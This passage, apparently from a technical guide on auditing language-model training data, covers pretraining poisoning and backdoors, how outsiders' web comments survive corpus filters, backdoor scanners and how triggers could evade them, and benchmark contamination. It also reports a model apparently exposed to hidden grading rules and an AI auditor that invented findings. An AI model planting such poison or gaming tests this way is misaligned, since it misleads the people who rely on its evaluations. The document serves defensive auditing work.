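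One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In a second experiment, the team resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

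These behaviors are narrow, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes them as simple and low-stakes. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for something subtler, or for a model trained on trillions of tokens. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior, in which a trigger makes an AI agent run a harmful command. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of test prompts.

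The count isn't always what matters, either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of poison in fine-tuning data and found that its effect depended on its share of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. So the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold, but it is a good reason to ignore a developer's claim that any poison would be a negligible fraction of the corpus.

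### Why random reading fails

Random samples often miss rare problems even in one supplier's delivery, and a whole corpus is far larger. Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, and an auditor reads a random million. By the same formula as for the delivery, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − e^(−1,000,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22 percent.

One person reading a document a minute would need more than eight years of working days to read a million documents. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one malicious document would require reading about 12 million. This estimate assumes that readers recognize a malicious document on sight. If they miss half of them, the chance for a million documents falls to about 12 percent.

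Suppose the records show that outsiders could write to only one source, which holds 10 million documents. If the poison is there, a sample of 120,000 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned document. An archivist looking for more of John Drewe's forgeries would similarly start with the boxes Drewe had requested.

### How much of the web outsiders can reach

The largest source for most corpora is the web, where readers can often add text to other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reader's comment would end up in a training corpus. The team worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live websites.

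They first scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl dump and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced those comments with test text and ran a standard text extractor, which kept 71.9 percent of them. Finally, they applied the filters that Ai2 used for its open corpus, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent of crawled pages.

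Most of the losses came from filters for length, repetition, language and quality. These filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a malicious comment on a good page can pass with it. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 percent, and removing duplicate documents made no difference.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Ai2's corpus. Earlier work on poisoning had concentrated on Wikipedia, so researchers seem to have focused on the smaller of the two possible routes for poisoned data. However, the 0.13 percent figure for comment pages is a share of crawled pages, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished corpus. Since filtering removes most crawled pages, comment pages probably make up well over 0.13 percent of the finished corpus.

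The estimate may still overstate what a stranger could do. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23 percent of pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account, and some site owners block automated posts in ways that a stored page doesn't show. Other developers' crawlers and filters may also work differently. The 0.13 percent measures exposure and doesn't show how many pages anyone has poisoned.

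The team used the same method to rule out adverts, which had looked like a similar risk because advertisers also put text on other people's pages. It examined more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages and found no text adverts, because adverts load later, in the reader's browser. It then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, and still no advertiser's words appeared in the page's own text. An auditor can therefore give adverts low priority.

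### Whether poison survives later training

A poisoned document can reach the corpus and still have little effect on the product. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of material favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

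The largest model did so 52.5 percent of the time when its training text was clean. The figure rose to 63.7 percent when planted material made up 0.001 percent of the tokens, and to 71.5 percent at 0.1 percent. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, then removed most of the difference. After tuning on clean data, the two poisoned models scored 53.6 and 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the clean one. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so the remaining gap could be noise. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

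Souly and colleagues similarly found that tuning nearly eliminated the language switch they had planted. But Hu and colleagues found that a behavior involving harmful commands survived a full course of clean tuning when poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, and that it was stronger in larger models. The teams planted different behaviors and tuned their models differently, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, an auditor can't rely on later training instead of checking the corpus.

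Good benchmark scores don't rule out poisoning either. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, while the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which medical falsehoods making up 0.001 percent of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8 percent but left benchmark scores unchanged.

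### Ranking sources by who can write to them

The audit starts with the manifest. For each source, the auditor asks who could have added or changed text before the developer stored its copy, and whether anyone reviewed the additions. In the worked example, the auditor might rank the sources as follows, from most to least exposed.

| Source | Share of tokens | Who could have added text |
|---|---|---|
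| Forum posts from a broker | 15% | Anyone with a forum account, then the scraping firm, the reseller and the broker |
| Web pages | 52% | Site owners, and readers where a page takes comments or edits |
| Public code collection | 12% | Anyone who could publish a project on the hosting site |
| Model-written exercises | 7% | Authors of the text the model worked from, and whoever wrote its instructions |
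| Licensed newspaper archive | 14% | The newspaper's staff, and readers if the delivery includes their comments |

An auditor should split the web pages into groups, because a government site and an unmoderated blog shouldn't have the same rank. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers flag pages with open comment forms, or extract comments separately from the article and filter them more strictly. They also warn that poison could more easily make up a large share of the text in a language with little online writing, so an auditor should move sources in those languages up the list.

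Model-written text should get the same rank as the most exposed text it was written from. Graf and colleagues had a model rephrase poisoned pages in the style of an encyclopedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of the documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7 percent, but false claims about a company survived in 65.3 percent. Rewriting is therefore a decent defence against crude triggers, but it can also carry a stranger's claim into a source whose manifest entry names only the model.

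The later steps each need records that the developer must have kept, and each has a blind spot.

| Step | Record it needs | Poison that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the sources | The original publisher and every later handler | Text from an insider or a trusted supplier |
| Compare snapshots | Each page's address and crawl date, plus older copies | Text already present in the oldest copy |
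| Search for clusters | The full text from before duplicate removal | Text with no wording in common |
| Test the model | The weights, and a clean model for comparison | Behavior that the tests don't provoke |
| Trace back | An identifier that follows each document through processing | Text that lost its identifier in a merge or rewrite |
| Retrain without the source | Separately stored sources, the code and the settings | Poison spread over several sources |

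### Looking for the text

The auditor compares the corpus copy of a page with earlier copies and extracts whatever is new, which hashes alone can't reveal. This matters most when a developer keeps the latest copy of a page, as in *Olmo 3*, because that copy has had the longest time to collect additions. Nearly all new comments will be harmless, but the same unusual claim on forty unrelated sites within a month deserves a closer look.

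To find such repetition, auditors need to search for clusters of near-identical passages rather than near-identical documents, because the same comment under two different articles produces two documents that look nothing alike overall. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment began with ordinary text from different sources but all contained the same trigger. Comparing whole documents could easily have missed them, but searching for rare phrases that recur in unrelated documents would have found them.

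Ordinary cleaning can destroy this evidence. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier Ai2 corpus, describes a stage that removed 18.7 percent of paragraphs as exact copies of others. If 250 pages had carried the same malicious paragraph, that stage would have left one copy. This would probably have made the poison ineffective, but it would have missed slightly reworded versions and removed the most obvious sign of a campaign. The developer should therefore log what it removes as a duplicate, with the addresses and dates.

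Most clusters will be licence notices, press releases and spam, and an auditor may want an AI model to sort them, but the model may invent findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested whether a model could find three errors planted in each of a set of academic papers, using batches of different sizes. When given too many papers at once, the model invented errors and presented them in a fluent, well-organized report. An auditor should use small batches, require an exact quotation for each finding, and use ordinary software to confirm that the quoted words are in the file.

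Some poisoned data contains no suspicious wording. Draganov and colleagues had a model write short answers to everyday questions after telling it to favor, for example, the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that showed the preference, yet other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. None of the eleven data-level defences they tested reliably prevented this, including a filter built with exact knowledge of the attack. The experiments covered fine-tuning, mostly with every answer poisoned, so they don't show that the method would work in a web-sized corpus. They are most relevant to the model-written exercises. Reading those exercises may reveal nothing, so the auditor needs a record of which model wrote them and under what instructions.

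### Looking for the behavior

An auditor can also start from the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. The scanner gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, looks for strings that recur, and ranks possible triggers by their effects on the model's output and internal workings. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

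*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but the clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The tests also included no models larger than 14 billion parameters, and an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a trigger to avoid it.

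The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned data, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose hidden behavior is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages the model generated without a prompt was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the behavior. Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase for a scanner to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers models that give slanted answers whenever a user asks for a particular kind of task.

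Asking the model directly sometimes works. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a judge model flagged something odd in every round of questions to a model with an unconditional preference, but also in 30 percent of the rounds with a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

An auditor should find out what a test misses before relying on a negative result. Gaperon-8B, an open model, is useful for this because its makers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). If a test can't find a known trigger, its failure to find one in another model is very weak evidence that none exists. Passing this check shows only that the test can find similar triggers.

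### Confirming the source

A suspicious passage's identifier should lead the auditor to the page, the crawl date and the supplier. The auditor can then pull everything else with the same origin, as a developer would after discovering a forged contract. If the audit began with odd model behavior, attribution methods can suggest which documents to examine first. None of this establishes a motive, because a model can also learn from propaganda and spam that people post in comment sections for human readers or search engines. The developer should remove the text whether or not it was aimed at the model, but shouldn't accuse anyone of an attack without outside evidence such as account records.

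The final step is to train two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the suspect source, and see whether the behavior disappears without it. This requires the developer to have kept its sources separate. *OLMo* (2024) describes a corpus stored that way, with 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 2,180 billion from Common Crawl. Wikipedia would be simple to leave out, but leaving out Common Crawl would remove most of the corpus and change the model in so many ways that the comparison would provide little evidence about what caused the behavior. This is another reason to split the web pages by exposure.

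The auditor can use small models to save money, since Souly and colleagues found similar results across a wide range of sizes. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four multi-GPU machines. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because models trained on the same data differ by chance. If the behavior appears only in the models trained on the source, the source is very likely responsible. If it appears in neither version, the models may have been too small, since Hu and colleagues' poison worked better in larger ones.

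The test can also miss a poisoned source. Suppose 500 malicious documents are split evenly between the forum posts and the web pages. Leaving out either source still leaves 250, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the behavior would persist and neither source would appear to be the cause. The auditor should first leave out all the exposed parts of the corpus together, and then put them back one at a time.

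## Auditing for test questions in the training data

Leaked test questions are easier to search for than poisoned text, because the maker of a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) can supply every question, while an auditor who suspects poisoning doesn't know what text to look for. Contamination is the presence of those questions or their answers in training data. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, so its score no longer predicts how it will do on new problems.

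Leaked test questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. A model trained on leaked solutions to a test of breaking into computers looks more dangerous. If the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model trained on the approved answers may refuse those exact requests but comply with slightly different ones. The second error is worse because a developer might release the model because of its score.

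### Kinds of leak

In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare a contaminated model to a student who, before an exam, sees the questions in different words, hears that most of the answers are C, gets the questions themselves, or gets the questions with the answers. Test questions can leak into training data by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three sources: web pages that quote test questions, public datasets that include them, and model-written text based on them.

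Here is an invented arithmetic question: "A baker packs 144 rolls into boxes of 12 and sells each box for 5 dollars. How much money does the baker take?" It could leak into the training data in several forms.

| Kind of leak | Example | Would a search for the question's wording find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The question on a quiz site | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Rolls go in boxes of a dozen at 5 dollars a box. What does a baker earn from 144?" | Usually not |
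| Translation | A French version on a school's website | Only if the auditor also searches in French |
| Discussion | A forum reply: "That's 12 boxes at 5 dollars, so 60" | Usually not |

Researchers disagree about whether a question without its answer counts as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) generally excludes it, while *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes it. Two auditors who find the same files could therefore disagree about whether a corpus is contaminated. It is better to report questions with answers separately from questions without them.

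The best time to find leaked test questions in a translated corpus is before translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, searched the English source documents for test questions for an experiment but did not clean the released corpus.

### The standard search

Most developers look for runs of matching words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words in a run. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open corpus, describes the preparation in detail:

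1. Normalise the text by standardising its characters, converting it to lower case, splitting it into words and dropping very common ones.
2. Cut each test question into every possible run of n words, with n set to 13. A question of m words has m − n + 1 runs.
3. Discard runs that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate, or that also occur in the benchmark's official practice questions.

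The software then looks for the remaining runs in each training document and flags any document that contains one.

The choice of n matters a lot. The baker question has 23 words if the auditor keeps common words. Suppose the corpus contains five documents that resemble the question.

| Document | Real leak? | Longest shared run | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 23 words | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
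| Copy with "trays" and "tray" for "boxes" and "box" | Yes | 10 words | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| "A baker sells 20 loaves for 3 dollars. How much money does the baker take?" | No | 8 words | False alarm | False alarm | Not flagged |
| "The school fair sells each box for 5 dollars." | No | 6 words | False alarm | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| The paraphrase above | Yes | 2 words | Missed | Missed | Missed |

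Raising n from 5 to 13 removes both false alarms, but the search then misses the copy with trays. No practical value of n catches the paraphrase, because that would require searching for two-word runs, which would flag much of the web.

Some developers require more than one matching run. According to Jiang and colleagues, Google counted a test item as contaminated for its PaLM model if at least 70 percent of the item's eight-word runs were in the corpus. If the copy with trays were the only leak, 3 of the baker question's 16 runs, or 19 percent, would match, and the question would be counted as clean.

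The same trade-off arises in real audits. The K2-Horizon team raised n from 5 to 8 for questions so that a match needed a longer overlap. Short questions are especially hard to handle. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorization, reports that removing every document that matched a short test item could remove too much of the corpus, so the team dropped the matching test items instead.

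### What recent searches found

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) searched about 62 million web documents for questions from nine benchmarks. It flagged and removed 243 documents, about four in a million, which together contained 517 test items.

That rate is small as a share of the corpus, but the effect on a score depends on how much of the test leaked. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, accounted for 322 of the 517 items. If these all came from its main test set of 14,042 questions, about 2.3 percent of the test had leaked.

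Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with a test item. They found 841 such documents per billion tokens in a high-quality web source. The FLUX corpus, with about 60 billion tokens, had roughly 4 per billion. The corpora and benchmarks differed, but much of the 200-fold gap probably comes from the different matching rules. A contamination rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the matching rule is reported with it.

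Auditors also need to check flagged documents by hand. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a corpus of 159.6 million model-written documents, confirmed contamination in only 17. The search also found 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading test, but all were false alarms. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a document can easily share text with the test without containing any of its questions.

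### Whether rewriting removes the leak

Developers increasingly use models to rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables or question-and-answer lists, then train on the rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues found an average of 735 flagged documents per billion tokens in their rewritten text, 13 percent fewer than the 841 in the source. They concluded that rewriting doesn't amplify contamination.

Rewriting does not consistently reduce the count. When a Llama 3.2 model did the rewriting, the count was 858, slightly above the source. REWIRE, another team's rewritten corpus, had about 1,900. Rewriting can also change document length, which affects the count per billion tokens even if the number of leaks stays the same.

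More importantly, an auditor can't tell from a word search whether rewriting removed a leak or only reworded it. If a model turns a page containing the baker question into a tutorial on division, the ten-word match may disappear while the method and the answer remain. Leaked answers could survive rewriting, as false claims about companies often did in the poisoning experiments. To find out, an auditor could find the rewritten version of each flagged source page by its identifier and have someone check whether it still gives away the answer.

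In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for text that matched test questions in meaning. They used software that places texts with similar content close together, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They covered 1 percent of the pretraining data for Ai2's Olmo 3 and all of its post-training data, which is used to tune the model after pretraining. They found an equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76 percent of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these equivalents.

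Their definition is broad, however. A training text counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even if the text poses a more general task. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain many times. Calling that a leak seems harsh, since a programmer who had practised the same task would be a better programmer. The finding is stronger evidence that MBPP is a poor test of the ability to solve new problems than that anyone mishandled the data.

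### How much a leak raises scores

*LeakScale* (2026) points out that a model can train on a test question without changing its answer, so finding a leaked question in the training data doesn't show what effect it had. To measure the effect, researchers add known test questions to the training data and compare the results with a training run without them.

The early experiments used small models that are now mainly of historical interest. Jiang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch. Its score on SQuAD rose from 9.1 to 9.8 when the corpus included only the test's input texts, and to 11.5 when it also included the prompts and correct answers. Palavalli and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2 further and found that similar material from outside the test often helped as much as the test itself.

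Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used a newer architecture and a harder task in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Ten copies or fewer barely changed the scores, while about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the training text, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to the level of the clean models, so the contaminated models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems.

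Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result by fine-tuning larger models. They took 10,000 clean examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean runs on the other half of MuSR, which had not leaked. Olmo 3's gap was partly due to its clean run getting worse. The team based its "realistic" rate of leakage on MBPP because it had found no equivalents of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's data.

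The two studies differ in model size, training stage and type of problem, so both results may be right. An auditor can't always expose contamination by rewording a test, because some leaks also help the model answer questions it has never seen.

Deliberate leaks can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3 percent after fine-tuning on a mix that included three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data. Fine-tuning on a much larger clean dataset raised the average further, to 61.2 percent.

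Without a clean model for comparison, developers often compare scores on test items that overlap with the corpus and items that don't, but this can give the wrong answer. *HRM-Text* (2026) found a significant advantage from overlap on one reading test when it matched 13-grams, but none when it matched 20-grams. Jiang and colleagues tried a similar split on a model they had deliberately trained on the whole test, and the "clean" and "dirty" groups scored about the same. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed the overlaps from both the test and the training data, which is more convincing but requires training another model.

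Leaked test questions don't necessarily change which model ranks first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions and found that contamination mostly raised their scores together, with a few detectable exceptions.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base looks like one of the exceptions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before tuning) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. The ERNIE model then wrote out other questions from the same test. Across many runs, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, including a typo. It also reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. This is strong evidence that the questions were in its training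 data, because the prompts contained none of the ones it reproduced.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This correction is probably too large, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Its true rank is uncertain, and its published scores are not a reliable guide to it.

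### Markers, new tests and private tests

Some benchmark makers put a long random code in every test file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort and works well against careless copying of whole files. It fails when someone copies a question without the code, or when text extraction removes the code. If a model can complete the code, it has almost certainly trained on some document containing it, but that document could be a software manual that quotes the code without any questions. Failure to complete the code doesn't rule out training on the questions, since a developer can delete the code and keep the rest.

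Using questions written after a model was trained keeps them out of its training data for a while. Stated knowledge cut-offs are unreliable, so it is safer to use questions written after the model's release date. Even then, question writers may reuse old problems, and the next model can train on the new ones once they are public. New tests also tend to be small. On a 50-question test, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points.

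Private tests stay useful longer than public ones, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If the model runs on the developer's servers, running the test also sends the questions to the developer, so the test's owner needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them.

Hiding part of a test from the model during the test is not enough either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives AI agents computing tasks and grades them by rules they don't see. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. In a separate test, the newer model's output listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader required for a piece of choral music. That example is weak evidence by itself, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges, but the increase from 1 task to 9 is harder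 to explain without some exposure to the grading rules.

Auditors can also compare scores on old and new versions of a test. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8 percent of attempts at 89 familiar programming tasks and 68.0 percent after small changes to the requirements or starting code. Memorization could explain the drop, but so could harder tasks. To measure how much harder the new versions are, the auditor needs a model that can't have seen the original tasks, such as one released before them. A small drop doesn't prove that the data is clean, because leaks can raise scores on new questions of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting scores on a different benchmark from the same field. If a model improves on only one of the benchmarks, it may have learned that test without getting better at the skill it is meant to measure.

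### What an exclusion claim needs

None of these tools shows that a benchmark was absent from the training data. Suppose the developer in the worked example claims that its model never trained on a set of 500 test questions. To check this, as with any exclusion claim, the auditor needs a complete manifest, which here must also cover post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that Ai2 had used for reinforcement learning. A search of the pretraining corpus alone could have missed them.

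The developer also has to commit to the corpus before training, so that it can't give the auditor a cleaner version later. If a search before training leads the developer to remove documents, the developer should commit to the remaining corpus, and the auditor should search it again.

The auditor and the developer should agree on what counts as a match before anyone searches, because a developer that can adjust the n-gram length afterwards can usually find a value that gives a low count. The rule should specify how to normalise the text, which languages to cover, and whether a question without its answer counts as a match. The auditor can estimate what the rule misses by adding 200 paraphrased questions to a copy of the corpus. If the search finds 12 of them, it catches about 6 percent of paraphrases of that kind.

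Finally, someone other than the developer should run the search. Ai2 had tried to remove test questions from its data and had no apparent wish to cheat, but outsiders still found the ZebraLogic puzzles, which they could do only because Ai2 publishes its data. Ai2 has since fixed the error. For a secret corpus, an independent searcher could hold both the corpus and the test questions, without the developer seeing a private test or the test's owner seeing the corpus. The searchable hashes in Training Witnesses could find exact matches without revealing most of the text.

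The resulting claim would be only that no document in the committed corpus shares a run of eight or more words with any of the 500 questions, and that the search catches about 6 percent of paraphrases. Few developers would publicize such a narrow claim, but an outsider could check it.

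## Tracing a learned behaviour to training data

Tracing a finished model's odd behaviour back to the text that caused it is harder than finding leaked test questions, because the auditor doesn't know the wording in advance. Suppose the model from the worked example keeps recommending one brand of herbal sleeping pill, and the auditor suspects the broker's forum posts. The auditor needs to find out whether the corpus contains text like the model's answers, whether that text helped cause the behaviour, and whether the behaviour would disappear if the model were trained without it.

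Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The forum posts may praise the pill even though the model learned about it from shop pages. The posts may also have contributed, but removing them would change nothing if the shop pages alone would have been enough.

### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a response from one of Ai2's models with everything the model trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The comparison takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical 450-token response.

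The tool is fast because Ai2 sorts the corpus in advance. Each position in the corpus becomes an entry that consists of all the text from there onward, and the software puts the entries in order, as in a dictionary. Identical phrases end up next to each other, and a search can find them by repeatedly halving the list. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The tool then works as follows:

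1. From each position in the response, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the corpus. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. For each run, it multiplies together the frequencies of the run's tokens in the corpus. A low product means that the run is long or unusual. It keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them with BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared rare words.

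The result is good evidence that a phrase was in the training data, and for most web pages it includes the page's address. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response. Similarly, a curator who finds a vase shaped like the museum's in a report on an excavated grave has a lead, but the resemblance doesn't establish that the museum's vase came from that grave.

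Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, the renamed variables broke the match into short, common pieces, and the true source no longer ranked first.

An auditor who can't get the corpus can search a substitute. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used an index of public text from before 2023 to study the polished, hedging style that people associate with chatbots. For a text of N words, let ℓᵢ be the length of the longest run starting at word i that appears in the index. Then

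overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / N, with n = N.

If a four-word text appears in the index as one run, the lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.5. If only its two halves appear, the lengths are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the density is 1.5.

The team took the openings of human-written news articles, stories, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and compared the human continuations with those of base models and of the same models after post-training. In all five kinds of writing, the human text overlapped most with the index and the post-trained models' text overlapped least. This suggests that much of the chatbot style comes from post-training, so an auditor who searched only the pretraining corpus would miss that source.

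The comparison has a flaw, since the two kinds of model received differently formatted prompts. But when the team gave three pairs of models the same prompts, an AI-writing detector still flagged the post-trained models far more often. The index is also only a stand-in for pretraining text, so a match doesn't show that any particular model trained on the passage.

### Estimating a document's influence

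Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if the model had trained without one item. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard score for a training item z and an output z′:

influence(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the output, a list giving, for each weight in the model, how fast that loss would change if the weight rose slightly. g(z) is the same for the training item z. H is the curvature of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the weights. A positive score means that removing z should raise the loss on the output and so make the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training items gives the estimated change in loss from removing z.

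The auditor of an invented model with only two weights wants to know whether a forum post or a shop page did more to make the model produce a sentence recommending the pill.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the model's sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the forum post | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient for the shop page | 0 | 2 |
| Curvature | 4 | 1 |

For each weight, the auditor multiplies the two gradients and divides by the curvature, then adds the results:

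- Forum post: (1 × 2) / 4 + (1 × 0) / 1 = 0.5.
- Shop page: (1 × 0) / 4 + (1 × 2) / 1 = 2.

Without the curvature correction, both documents would score 2. The correction matters because the post affects only weight 1, which the rest of the data constrains more tightly, so leaving out the post would barely change the model.

A model with a billion weights has a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to compute or store, so researchers use approximations. GradSim leaves out the curvature, TrackStar estimates it from how the gradients vary together, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer with much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Because it measures the effect of one item at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a group.

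Sindlinger and colleagues tested all three approximations on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it.

Up to 86 percent of the top sentences contained the pattern in "there are few cars". The best result was 51 percent for two other patterns and 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which a plain BM25 search found every time. The best result for facts was 35 percent. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, many of the top sentences mentioned only Paris.

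Those percentages somewhat understate the method's value, because a sentence can help without containing the whole pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the test was easier than an audit, because the team ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one, and an auditor often has no such pair.

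The results also varied by method. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a claim about the data, even when other methods give negative results. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree on the method before anyone computes a score, and the auditor should report every method tried.

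### Removing the text and retraining

The direct way to find out whether a behaviour depends on some text is to retrain the model without that text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking attributions for grammatical patterns this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

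Besides a model trained without the suspect text, the auditor needs one trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen text, to check whether any removal of that size would change the behaviour. With three random seeds each for the full corpus and the two reduced versions, the test would take nine runs, or 180,000 GPU-hours at Tice and colleagues' rate.

Fine-tuning experiments take far less compute, and their results are discouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples from Ai2's post-training data. They estimated how much each example would contribute to each of seven behaviors, such as using bold type, arguing both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. Their scoring methods included a language model that read each example, a probe (a small classifier that works on the model's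 internal activity) and a version of K-FAC.

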